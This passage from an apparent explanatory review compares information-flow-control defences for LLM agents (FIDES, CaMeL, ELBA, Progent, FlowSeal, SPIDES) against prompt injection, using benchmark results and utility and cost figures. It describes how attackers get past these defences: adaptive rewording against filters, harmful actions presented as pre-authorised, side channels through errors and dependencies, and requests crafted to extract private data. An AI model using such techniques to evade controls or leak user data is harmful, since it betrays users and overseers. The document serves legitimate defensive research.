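| Workspace (office work) | 40 | 14 | 560 |
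| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Total | 97 | 35 | 949 |

An older version has only six workspace goals and therefore 629 attacks. Researchers still use both, so percentages from different papers aren't strictly comparable.

A low attack success rate can mean that the agent is bad at its job, because an agent that struggles to send an email will struggle whether the request comes from its user or an attacker. In the original *AgentDojo* results (2024), attacks succeeded 47.7% of the time against GPT-4o and less than 1% of the time against Command-R+, but Command-R+ completed only about a quarter of the ordinary tasks.

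The newest models can resist every test attack without a defence, as GPT-5.5 did in the test with teams of agents, so adding one can't improve their score.

### FIDES with and without policy checks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o and averaged the results over five runs. They used a version of the attack in which the attacker knows which tools the agent has. After reviewing the successful attacks by hand, they arrived at these counts:

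| Planner | Successful attacks without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic (the plain agent loop with labels) | 152 | 0 |
| Hidden variables that the model can't open | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

The basic planner also had zero successful attacks once the software enforced the policies, so the security comes from these checks. The hidden variables mainly help the agent get more work done under them. Without the checks, a FIDES agent could open a hidden email and follow the instructions in it.

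AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted 160 successes for the basic planner, 23 for FIDES without checks and 3 for FIDES with them. Costa and colleagues removed three kinds of case:

- **Blocked calls:** AgentDojo counts one Slack attack as successful as soon as the agent requests a certain tool, even if the policy then blocks the request.
- **Permitted actions:** the policies allow some of the things the attacker asks for, such as a calendar event with no participants, or a Slack message without links that everyone in the channel may read.
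- **Text-only attacks:** one travel attack only makes the agent recommend a particular place to the user.

Removing the blocked calls is right, since nothing happened. Whether the other two removals are right depends on what the defence is supposed to do. A Slack message can be harmless under a policy about secrets and still be something the user didn't ask for. For an agent that writes drafts, a planted recommendation is a harm the user would care about. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't protect against it, and suggest showing the user that the text is untrusted. The zero therefore means that no attack in the set broke the policies.

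The labels in this test were also more accurate than a real developer could expect. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted wherever the benchmark places an attack, so no attack could arrive through a source wrongly labelled as trusted. The test therefore measures only how well FIDES enforces correct labels.

It also shows that a result of zero successful attacks depends on which attacks are tested. The tested policies did not check the labels on a call's arguments, so an email could go to an address substituted by the attacker, as in the Bob task. None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded this way, but an attacker who knew about the weakness could exploit it.

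### CaMeL's results in other people's tests

According to Narisetty and colleagues, DeepMind reported no successful injections within CaMeL's threat model in a test that used OpenAI's o3. Other groups' tests gave mostly similar results. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted DeepMind's published code and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded. *Kairos* (2026) ran CaMeL with its policies on and found that 0.2% of attacks succeeded with GPT-4.1 and 0.4% with another model. Both papers present rival defences, so neither group had a reason to overstate CaMeL's security.

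Peters-Gill and colleagues found slightly higher attack success rates when several CaMeL agents worked together without policies: 0.5% with GPT-4.1 and 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 36.1% and 24.6% for the same models without CaMeL. The successful attacks on the CaMeL agents all came from boundary laundering, which can't happen with a single agent.

The small differences between the other accounts could have several causes, including the model, the adapted code and the scoring. DeepMind excluded text-only attacks from CaMeL's threat model, for example, while AgentDojo's automatic scoring counts them. The differences are too small to change the conclusion that CaMeL stops nearly all of this benchmark's attacks.

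### ELBA and the assumption that the attacker wins

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) compare CaMeL with their own system, ELBA. An ELBA agent acts by writing short programs in Haskell, a language whose types record what a program is allowed to do, such as reading a file or sending a message. ELBA rejects any program with the wrong type before running it. For information-flow control, ELBA uses LIO, an existing Haskell library that lowers a program's privileges when the program reads untrusted data, much like Biba's low-water mark.

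Unlike CaMeL, ELBA doesn't need a complete plan in advance. A program can call another copy of the agent to read some data and write the next program. If that copy reads a stranger's message, it loses privileges, but the agent that called it can keep its own by not reading the copy's answer.

Zhou and colleagues ran both systems on AgentDojo's Slack environment with Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT 5.4. Both resisted all 105 attacks with every model and with three wordings of the attack. They also resisted every attack with their policies switched off, so the comparison can't show which system is safer.

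ELBA did complete more tasks than CaMeL. With policies on and no attack, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. With attacks present, ELBA completed 40 to 52 of 105 and CaMeL 22 to 30. ELBA took about three times as long, because it calls the model again whenever it needs to react to data. Each system also had its own policies, which may explain part of the gap in completed tasks.

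The more informative test gave up on persuading the model. Zhou and colleagues changed ELBA so that whenever a copy of the agent received data containing an attack, the software deleted the real task and gave the copy only the attacker's text. This simulates an attacker who always succeeds in taking over the model that reads the data. They ran the 105 attacks seven times with each model, making 735 attacks:

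| Model | Attacks resisted without policies | With policies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 |

The automatic scoring marked 29 of the runs with policies as successful attacks because it counts any visit to a certain web page as a success. Zhou and colleagues checked all 29 and found no policy violations.

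This is stronger evidence for information-flow control than a zero success rate for the ordinary attacks, because up to 42% of the forced attacks succeeded without a policy. The test is also fair, since a system that is claimed not to depend on the model's judgement should stay secure when that judgement fails. But the test covered only the benchmark's five Slack attack goals, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test CaMeL or FIDES this way.

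### Why a fixed set of attacks says little

Attackers can study a defence before attacking it, but Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers tested CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems mostly on attacks chosen before those systems existed. Researchers had tested filters and specially trained models the same way, and most of those defences failed once attackers adapted to them, as described earlier.

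An attacker can fairly easily adapt to a filter by rewording the text until it gets through, but rewording doesn't change a label. Someone attacking FIDES or CaMeL would have to find a harmful action that the policy allows, place text in a source that the software wrongly trusts, deceive the person who approves exceptions, or leak data in a way that labels don't track. Narisetty and colleagues propose testing for most of these, but AgentDojo's fixed attacks weren't designed for that.

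Some systems also depend on a model for their security. For example, an attacker might persuade the model that writes Progent's rules to allow a harmful call. Narisetty and colleagues tested this in June 2026, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write Progent's rules. They combined the first eight tasks in each of three environments with all the attacks and ran each combination three times.

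Their adapted attack presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised. The results were:

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
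| User tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the adapted attack, but that attack was weak. It did worse overall than the standard attack, probably because the gentler wording meant to fool the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to follow the attack's instructions.

The sample is also small. Each Slack run paired eight tasks with five attacks, giving only 40 attempts, so the drop from 10.8% to 4.2% means that successful attacks fell from about four per run to fewer than two. The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same tasks with the model's randomness turned down, so they show little about how Progent would do on other tasks. The workspace figures can't show any effect of the defence, because the model ignored those attacks even without it.

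Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They didn't try attacks that use only permitted tools, or attacks optimised with access to the model's internals. They left out the travel environment because the small model kept getting stuck in long loops. They work for LaunchSafe, a company building security tools on the same principle as Progent, so they have a commercial interest in the result. Progent's designers had earlier reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% for their own adapted attacks.

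Other groups have found higher attack success rates against Progent than the 1.0% its designers reported in their main test, even with fixed attacks. *SecureClaw* reports 24 successes in 629 attacks (3.8%), and *Kairos* reports 11.5% with GPT-4.1. These tests used different models and setups, but they suggest that Progent's protection varies more than CaMeL's.

### An attacker that learns from its failures

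*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stronger test that writes new attacks automatically. A language model looks at earlier attempts, guesses why they failed and writes a new one. The software tries the new attack on the defended agent, records how often it works, and repeats the process six times. The attacker sees only whether an attempt succeeded, as a real outsider might.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. On GPT-4o-mini, the new attacks did much better than the fixed ones against filters:

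| Defence | Method | Fixed attack | Automatically adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | filters incoming text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | filters incoming text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | filters incoming text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | limits actions, with a model as a judge | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard went from a perfect score to letting through more than a quarter of the attacks after only six rounds against an attacker who didn't know how the filter worked. DRIFT has rules about actions, but it also uses a model to spot conflicting instructions, and an attacker can try to fool that model.

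The new attacks reached a 7.7% success rate against Progent, no clear improvement on the fixed attack. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it usually also lost the most useful work. Ma and colleagues attribute its resistance to information-flow tracking, which makes the wording of an attack irrelevant as long as the policies are correct.

They also found that the attack's success rate depended on the user's request. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded 87.5% of the time on GPT-4o-mini when the user told the agent to do whatever some document said, and 63.9% and 43.3% of the time on the two kinds of task where the user named the action. Progent and DRIFT kept the success rate at or below 11% on every kind of task, partly because they often gave the agent read-only permission when the request named no action.

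*AutoDojo* is the best test so far of whether clever wording can beat these defences. It's less useful for finding other weaknesses, because the attacker doesn't know which defence it faces and only rewrites text. The attacker doesn't try to get a source mislabelled or deceive a person who approves exceptions. FIDES wasn't among the ten defences tested, so it's still unknown how it would do against an attacker who has read its policies.

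### Leaks that the labels don't see

CaMeL's designers looked for weaknesses in their own system and found some. Narisetty and colleagues report that they demonstrated two side channels, which are ways to learn a secret from how a system behaves instead of from the data it sends.

The first is an indirect dependency, like the invitation that goes out only if the emails mention a delay. If Ana's agent loads an outside web page once for every complaint in her inbox, whoever runs the page can count the complaints, even though the requests contain nothing private.

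The second uses errors. An attacker supplies data that makes the program fail only if some private value meets a condition. If the failure prevents a later action that the attacker would have seen, the attacker can tell from the missing action that the condition was met.

The designers also discuss a timing channel, where an observer learns something from how long the program takes, but CaMeL's software reduces it. They conclude that CaMeL is vulnerable to side-channel attacks. This is consistent with its AgentDojo scores, because the benchmark checks whether the agent completed the attacker's task, not what an observer could infer. FIDES has a similar gap, since its proof covers only explicit secrecy.

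Such leaks can occur without an attacker changing anything. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) argues that information-flow controls largely overlook what an agent's legitimate actions on the web reveal. Researchers had already inferred private information from the sequence of sites an agent visits. If Ana's agent searches for hotels near a particular cancer clinic, the booking site's operator can guess the reason even though the agent never mentions her health.

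### Getting secrets by asking

People can also get private data out of an agent through ordinary requests, with no injection at all. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, a study from September 2026, tested three ways to do this:

- **Shared work:** the outsider invites the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, so that disclosing the data looks like ordinary cooperation.
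- **Corrections:** the outsider lists true and false statements about someone and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The statements that remain are the true ones.
- **Two channels:** the outsider asks for a harmless reply by email, while a shared page asks for the details.

The main target was an agent whose prompt told it to verify who was asking and get the data owner's consent. Shim and colleagues compared this with FlowSeal, their own defence, in which ordinary software tracks which private records the agent has read and intercepts everything it writes or shares. They ran 105 scenarios three times each with DeepSeek-V3.2 and measured the share of sensitive items that leaked:

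| Method | Consent-checking prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared work | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Corrections | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The prompt had worked well against more obvious requests, with leak rates of 1.9% and 3.0%. It failed here because the model applies the rules only after it detects a request for private data. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the corrections method got 34.7% of the items past another model-based defence and none past FlowSeal.

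FlowSeal still relies on a model for one decision. Once the agent has read private records, the labels cover everything it writes, including harmless messages. So when the agent writes to an unfamiliar recipient, a separate model compares the message with the records and answers "safe" or "blocked". When Shim and colleagues replaced that model with a rule that always answered "safe", the leak rate for shared work rose to 24.9%. When the rule always answered "blocked", the agent couldn't complete any of its harmless tasks. The labels ensure that the check takes place, but much of the protection comes from the model's judgement, and Shim and colleagues say paraphrased secrets can get past it.

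FlowSeal also holds back information that it should release. When the owner was willing to consent, agents using FlowSeal shared the requested data only 32.7% of the time, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for agents using the prompt-based and filtering defences. This was mostly because the FlowSeal agents asked for consent less often.

The study excludes prompt injection and doesn't test FIDES or CaMeL. In the FIDES design that Costa and colleagues describe, ordinary software enforces the policies. Shim and colleagues mistakenly say that the language model enforces them, and argue that their attacks would therefore work on FIDES. How much FIDES would leak in response to these requests would depend on its policies, including whether they treat a deletion on a shared page as sending information.

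## How much useful work do these designs block?

In published tests, adding FIDES or CaMeL to an agent has stopped it from completing anywhere from a few percent of its tasks to all of them. Much of the difference comes from the kind of work. An agent that summarises and forwards email loses fairly few tasks, while one that pays bills or follows instructions in documents loses many more.

### FIDES in four environments

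Costa and colleagues measured how many of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks an agent finished without being attacked. In the table, "unprotected" means the plain agent loop with no policy checks. The basic planner is the same loop with policy checks and a single label for the whole history. The averages give each environment equal weight. Both models date from 2024, so these figures don't show what a current model would score.

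| Tasks completed (%) | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unprotected | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o, basic planner with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| o1, unprotected | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| o1, basic planner with policies | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
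| o1, FIDES with policies | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

Compared with the unprotected agent, FIDES lowers average task completion from 84% to 50% with GPT-4o and from 84% to 61% with o1. Weighting the averages by the number of tasks in each environment changes them by only a few points.

The paper's headline figures sound much better: FIDES completes 8% more tasks with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1. These are differences in percentage points, and both compare FIDES with the basic planner under policies:

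GPT-4o: 50.0 − 41.9 ≈ 8

o1: 60.8 − 44.4 ≈ 16

This comparison is fair for an operator who has already decided to enforce policies and is choosing a planner. It leaves out the drop in utility from enforcing the policies at all, which is 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1 even when FIDES is the planner.

The gap is smaller under attack, when the unprotected GPT-4o agent completes only 72% of the user's tasks and FIDES stays at 50%.

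Results also vary widely between environments, which the averages don't show. FIDES with o1 completes 64.5% of the workspace tasks, which are the closest to drafting email, while the unprotected agent completes 70.0%. In banking, FIDES with o1 falls 40 percentage points below the unprotected agent. In travel, FIDES does worse than the basic planner with both models. The policies allow many travel tools to run after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as no private data leaks, so they rarely block the basic planner. FIDES still hides the text in variables, which the model has to work around for little benefit.

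In these tests, a task failed if the agent couldn't finish it alone. In a real product, a user could approve a blocked call, but the tests had nobody to do this.

### Three reasons for a failed task

Costa and colleagues also ran FIDES with its policy checks switched off. This makes it possible to separate the tasks lost by hiding data from those lost to the policies:

| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
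| Unprotected | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, policies off | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| FIDES, policies on | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| Points lost by hiding data | 23.7 | 6.4 |
| Further points lost to policies | 10.6 | 16.8 |

Most of the loss with GPT-4o came from its trouble with hidden variables. Costa and colleagues reviewed the failures by hand and found that the model confused variable names and made unnecessary tool calls. It could use the quarantined model correctly but did so inconsistently. In one Slack task, the user had already named the channel, but the model still requested a list of all channels, which tainted its history unnecessarily.

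A better model can reduce this kind of loss. Switching from GPT-4o to o1 cut it from about 24 points to 6. The real improvement may be larger, because the researchers developed the variable-handling instructions using GPT-4o and the workspace tasks, then reused them for o1 and the other environments.

Other tasks fail because the policies work as intended. In banking, for example, the policy blocks a payment if the agent decided on it after reading a file, even if the file is a legitimate bill that the user wants to pay.

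A better model doesn't reduce the loss to policies. That loss was larger with o1, probably because a more capable agent reaches the forbidden action more often. Losses to policies and losses to model mistakes can also overlap. In the Slack example, a policy may block the last step only because the model made a mistake earlier.

The remaining cause is the share of data-dependent tasks, which include many of those that the policies forbid. Costa and colleagues expect an ideal model to complete all the other tasks under their policies, which gives a rough ceiling for each environment:

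| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-dependent tasks | 5% | 10% | 44% | 43% |
| Rough ceiling for FIDES | 95% | 90% | 56% | 57% |
| FIDES with o1 | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

In banking and Slack, o1 has almost reached the ceiling, so a better model would complete few additional tasks unless the policies also changed. In workspace and travel, o1 is still well below the ceiling. The ceiling isn't strict, because FIDES can complete a data-dependent task if the policies allow the actions that follow. A better model can't change the share of tasks that are data-dependent, because that depends on what people ask the agent to do.

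GPT-4o's scores are probably somewhat too high. By Costa and colleagues' classification, their simpler planner, which can't open hidden variables or use a quarantined model, should have been unable to complete any travel task properly. With GPT-4o it still scored 44% on those tasks, in some cases by recommending the right hotel without having seen any ratings. AgentDojo also gives credit for tasks where the right response is to do nothing, which an agent that can't read the data may do by default. With o1, the same planner scored 4% on the travel tasks, so o1 seems to have guessed much less.

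### CaMeL's 77%, and lower figures from other tests

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL's loss was 7 percentage points, compared with 23 for FIDES with o1.

These figures don't show that CaMeL blocks less work than FIDES. The o3 model is newer than either model in the FIDES tests, and model quality made a large difference to FIDES. Narisetty and colleagues also describe CaMeL's figures as results under attack, while the main FIDES figures are for runs without attacks. It is a coincidence that the undefended agents scored about 84% in both experiments. A fair comparison would run both systems with the same model, tasks and attacks, and equally strict policies.

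Other researchers have found much larger losses with CaMeL. Ma and colleagues measured completion without attacks on 57 AgentDojo tasks in banking, Slack and travel:

| Model | No defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 63.2% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 57.9% | 28.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 63.2% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 73.7% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 78.9% | 38.6% |

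CaMeL loses between 25 and 51 points, and Progent between 4 and 11. Ma and colleagues ran each configuration once, and a single task is worth almost two points, so the smaller differences could be chance. They also left out the workspace environment, where CaMeL would probably have done better because few of the tasks are data dependent. Most of the models they tested are small and cheap.

CaMeL's results vary across environments in a similar way to those of FIDES. In travel, where few tasks are data dependent, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 70% and 55% of the tasks, respectively, with or without CaMeL. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, fell from 65% to 10%. In Slack, every model completed far fewer tasks with CaMeL, only 19% to 43%. Larger models don't seem to solve this, since CaMeL did no better in Zhou and colleagues' Slack test, which included Claude Opus 4.8.

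### AgentDyn and tasks that change along the way

AgentDojo results may overstate how well these designs would work in practice, because agents can plan most of its tasks in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, count only 6 of the 97 tasks as needing a change of plan. Costa and colleagues class about 20 as data dependent, but that category includes tasks that a plan can cover with an `if` statement, such as booking a hotel only if its rating is above 4.

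AgentDyn is a benchmark of 60 harder tasks, divided equally between shopping, GitHub and daily life. They take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and typically involve three applications instead of one or two. Every task requires the agent to change its plan as it goes and to follow at least one helpful instruction from outside, so a defence can't succeed by ignoring all outside instructions.

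Suppose Ana asks her agent to make a payment of more than $500. The bank replies that it has emailed her a one-time code to confirm the payment, so the agent has to find the code in her inbox and enter it. CaMeL's program has no step for this unless the planning model included one in advance. Progent can add permissions during a task, but only if its rule-writing model infers that the payment now requires access to email.

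Li and colleagues tested twelve models in early 2026. These are the completion rates without attacks for five of them:

| Model | No defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |

Agents using CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the twelve models. Depending on the model, agents using Progent completed 1.7% to 28.3% of tasks, compared with 10.0% to 71.7% for undefended agents. Li and colleagues explain that Progent has trouble choosing the right permissions when there are many tools. Its mistakes add up over a long task until it has blocked almost everything the agent needs.

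The zeros show that CaMeL as published can't handle this kind of work, but the test was harsh in some ways. Li and colleagues noticed that agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so they told the agents to complete every task without asking. An assistant that stopped to ask Ana for her code would have failed the task, even though it had done part of the job. The setup may also have contributed to the zeros. Ma and colleagues ran Progent but not CaMeL on AgentDyn, noting that CaMeL would need extensive policies written for each environment. Foerster and colleagues' screen-using version of CaMeL also suggests that a planning model can prepare for common surprises, such as cookie banners, if instructed to.

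The AgentDyn team includes designers of DRIFT, a competing defence it also tested. DRIFT did better than CaMeL and usually better than Progent, but it completed only 30% of the tasks with GPT-4o, so the benchmark doesn't simply favour the team's own system.

Li and colleagues didn't test FIDES. An agent using FIDES could read the bank's message and change its plan, so it should complete more tasks than one using CaMeL. But many AgentDyn tasks end in a purchase, a payment or a change to an account. If the agent had opened untrusted text earlier in the task, FIDES would block that last step or ask a person to approve it. The result would therefore depend on the labels, particularly on whether the bank's messages counted as trusted.

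### A browser agent with 2026 models

The most recent evidence comes from *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, October 2026), by researchers at Microsoft and two European institutes. *SPIDES* applies the FIDES approach to agents that use a web browser, and relies on the owners of trusted websites to label the parts of each page.

The researchers built 28 linked websites and gave the agent 56 tasks. Combining their results for data-dependent and data-independent tasks gives these completion rates:

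| Model | Unprotected | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% |

SPIDES lowered scores by 5 to 11 points with three of the models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher with SPIDES because the provider's safety filter blocked fewer of its replies. Some tasks came with attachments that contained passwords or phishing messages, and the filter blocked the unprotected model's replies on those tasks. SPIDES hid the attachments from the main model.

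These losses are much smaller than those in the FIDES tests, but the two sets of tests treated policy violations differently. When an action broke a policy, SPIDES asked for approval, and in these runs the researchers approved every request. The policies therefore blocked almost nothing, and the results mainly show how well the models handled hidden content, not how much an agent could do without human approval.

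The same arrangement helps explain why SPIDES completed 92% to 99% of the data-dependent tasks. The researchers also used a "negative" version of each task, which probably means that the agent reads the data and finds it has nothing further to do. If so, these tasks were easier than handling a real bill or to-do list.

Hidden content still lowered the 2026 models' scores on data-independent tasks, by 7 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 8 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 14 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents also opened an average of 1.1 to 2.7 variables per task, although only 15 of the 56 tasks had actions that depended on the hidden data. This suggests that models still open variables they could have left closed.

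### Tokens, money and time

Designs with a quarantined model also cost more to run, because the agent makes extra model calls. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent and 2.73 times as many output tokens. The two ratios are so close that the bill would be about 2.8 times as high whatever the provider charges for each kind of token. Since CaMeL also completed fewer tasks, the cost of each completed task was about three times as high:

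2.8 × 84 ÷ 77 ≈ 3.1

An operator could reduce this by using a smaller, cheaper model as the quarantined model.

Zverev and colleagues estimate that SPIDES roughly doubles the cost of a task, from between $0.17 and $0.66 to between $0.37 and $1.42, depending on the model. They used GitHub Copilot's prices from September 2026 and charged all input at the full rate, although providers often discount text they have already processed. The increase is small in absolute terms for a task that would take a person several minutes, but it adds up for a company that runs thousands of tasks a day.

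Costa and colleagues give no figures for the overhead of FIDES, but they say its calls to the quarantined model add tokens and delay. Their implementation asked the quarantined model one question at a time and ran one tool at a time. For a meeting invitation, it might ask separately for the date, the time and the list of participants. They suggest combining such questions into one call and running independent tool calls in parallel, which should reduce the delay without changing the policies.

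## Can labels be made finer so that less work is blocked?

Once an agent reads one untrusted email, a simple labelling system marks everything the agent does afterwards as untrusted, including steps unrelated to the email. Security researchers use the term "label creep" for this spread of restrictive labels, which continues until the software blocks most actions.

Suppose Ana asks her agent, in one session, to summarise the day's email, book the usual meeting room and pay the office rent to a saved account. The software keeps one label for the whole history, and its policy allows bookings and payments only when that history is labelled trusted.

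| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the history | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana types her request | trusted | trusted | |
| The agent reads ten emails, one from a stranger | untrusted | untrusted | |
| The agent shows Ana the summary | untrusted | untrusted | allowed |
| The agent checks the room calendar | trusted | untrusted | allowed |
| The agent tries to book the room | | untrusted | blocked |
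| The agent tries to pay the rent | | untrusted | blocked |

The emails had nothing to do with the room or the rent. If the agent had done the three jobs in the opposite order, the policy would have allowed all of them. A join can only make a label more restrictive, so the trusted calendar doesn't undo the effect of the stranger's email. FIDES's hidden variables postpone the problem until the planning model opens one.

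### Rearranging the agents

Ana's company could give each job to a different agent, so the agent that pays the rent never reads email. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to measure how much such arrangements can help.

The simulation contains no language model. Most of the experiments use tasks with 20 tool calls, some of which need the output of others, and the software distributes the calls among 5 to 20 agents. Some calls return sensitive data. An agent that makes one of these calls, or handles a message with data from one, keeps the sensitive label for the rest of the task. Nothing can lower a label. The researchers measured

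utility loss = calls that return sensitive data or run under a sensitive label ÷ all calls

They compared four standard layouts, five random ones and, for each task, an ideal layout that links only the agents that need each other's data. The standard layouts include the star, where all messages go through a central agent, and the mesh, where every agent can message every other one directly.

Layouts with more direct links lost less utility, because an agent that only passes a message along still picks up its label. In a star, the central agent becomes sensitive early and spreads the label to every agent it later sends data to. With five agents and four sensitive calls per task, the star lost about 5 percentage points more than the ideal layout, and the mesh did about as well as the ideal. Across nine layouts, the rank correlation between utility loss and density (the share of possible links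 that exist) reached −0.96, where −1 means exactly opposite rankings. With so few layouts, this is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its exact strength.

Adding agents also reduced the loss, because each agent has a separate history, and so did giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents. But someone has to monitor every link between agents, and a mesh of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links, or 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty.

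Even the ideal layout had losses. Some loss is unavoidable under this measure, since a task in which 10 of the 20 calls return sensitive data has a loss of at least 50%. The rest comes from agents that need each other's sensitive data to do their work. Gregory and colleagues conclude that layout alone can't prevent the loss, and that these systems also need safe ways to lower labels. Their percentages measure how far labels spread rather than how much work a company would lose, because a policy may allow many calls under a sensitive label.

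### Running the model again without the untrusted text

A join also restricts answers that didn't need the restricted data. Suppose Ana asks when Project X will launch, and the agent finds the date in both the official plan and a stranger's email. The answer gets an untrusted label, even though the plan alone would have been enough.

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, keep only the labels of documents that influenced the answer. With two labels, trusted and untrusted, their method works like this:

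1. The model answers the question using all the documents.
2. The software measures how likely the model would be to give the same answer from the trusted documents alone.
3. If the answer is almost as likely, the software runs the model again with only the trusted documents.
4. The software discards the first answer and returns the second one, labelled trusted.

The test in step 3 is

U(answer | all documents) − U(answer | trusted documents) ≤ λ

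U is the negative of perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, and λ is the largest drop in U that the operator will accept.

The second answer's trusted label is correct even if this test is wrong about the influence of the stranger's email, because the model never saw that email in the run that produced the answer. A mistake in the test can only make the answer worse or leave it with an unnecessary untrusted label.

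The researchers wrote 40 conversations with an agent that uses search tools. In half of them, the agent could have answered without the untrusted document. They report that their method gave a more permissive label than the baseline in more than 85% of cases. On a harder set of news articles, with all the relevant articles available, the method improved 39% to 57% of the labels that could be improved. These tests used Llama 2, a model family from 2023.

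In the other half of the conversations, the answer depended on the untrusted document, so no method of this kind could have improved the label. The same is true of a summary of a stranger's email.

The method also requires a lot of computation with more detailed labels, such as lists of permitted readers, because the software may have to test many combinations. Costa and colleagues write that FIDES could support the method, but they left it out for simplicity. The agent that Girrens and Wang described in August 2026 still joins the labels of everything the quarantined model reads.

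### Choosing what the model may read

In *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a component called a screener predicts which parts of the history the next step needs before the model writes anything. The software joins the labels of those parts and blanks out everything with a label more restrictive than the joined one. The model then chooses its next tool call using only what remains. If the policy doesn't allow that call under the joined label, the software asks the user.

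For Ana's rent payment, a good screener would select her request and the saved account but not the emails. The software would hide the stranger's email, and the payment would go through with a trusted label.

The researchers built two screeners. One is a second language model that reads the history and lists the relevant parts. The other runs the text through a small open model and collects its attention scores, which measure how much the model weighs each earlier word when it produces the next one. A trained classifier uses these scores to predict which parts are relevant, and it was right 81% of the time on test data.

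That would be a poor score for a security check, but a screener's mistakes don't let untrusted text through under a trusted label. If the screener selects the stranger's email unnecessarily, Ana gets a question she didn't need. If it leaves out something important, the agent has to work without it. If an attacker gets the screener to select an email, the only effect is that the next step is labeled untrusted.

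Zhong and colleagues report that, on AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated a policy and lowered task completion under attack by less than 2%. They trained the attention classifier on 40 of the benchmark's test cases, so it might do worse on unfamiliar tasks. RTBAS treats any text without a label as public and trusted, so if a developer forgets to label a source, the screener can't make up for the omission.

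### Removing labels afterwards

*Sightline*, from November 2026, lets the model read all its inputs and write its output once, as usual. The software then estimates which inputs the output used and removes the labels of the others.

In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected prompts from open-source programs and found that 12–14% of the inputs inserted into the prompts never affected the output. Most labels in those programs were therefore justified, which limits how many labels any finer method could remove.

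It is hard to tell afterwards which inputs influenced an output. Removing an input and checking whether the output changes can miss its influence if the same information also appears elsewhere. *GIF* (2026) instead measures how much information a small change to an input's internal representation carries into the output. Xu and colleagues show that this signal nearly disappears when the model is very confident. For example, if an email contains the word "approved" and the model answers "yes" with near certainty, a slight change to the email barely affects the answer, even though the answer depended on the email.

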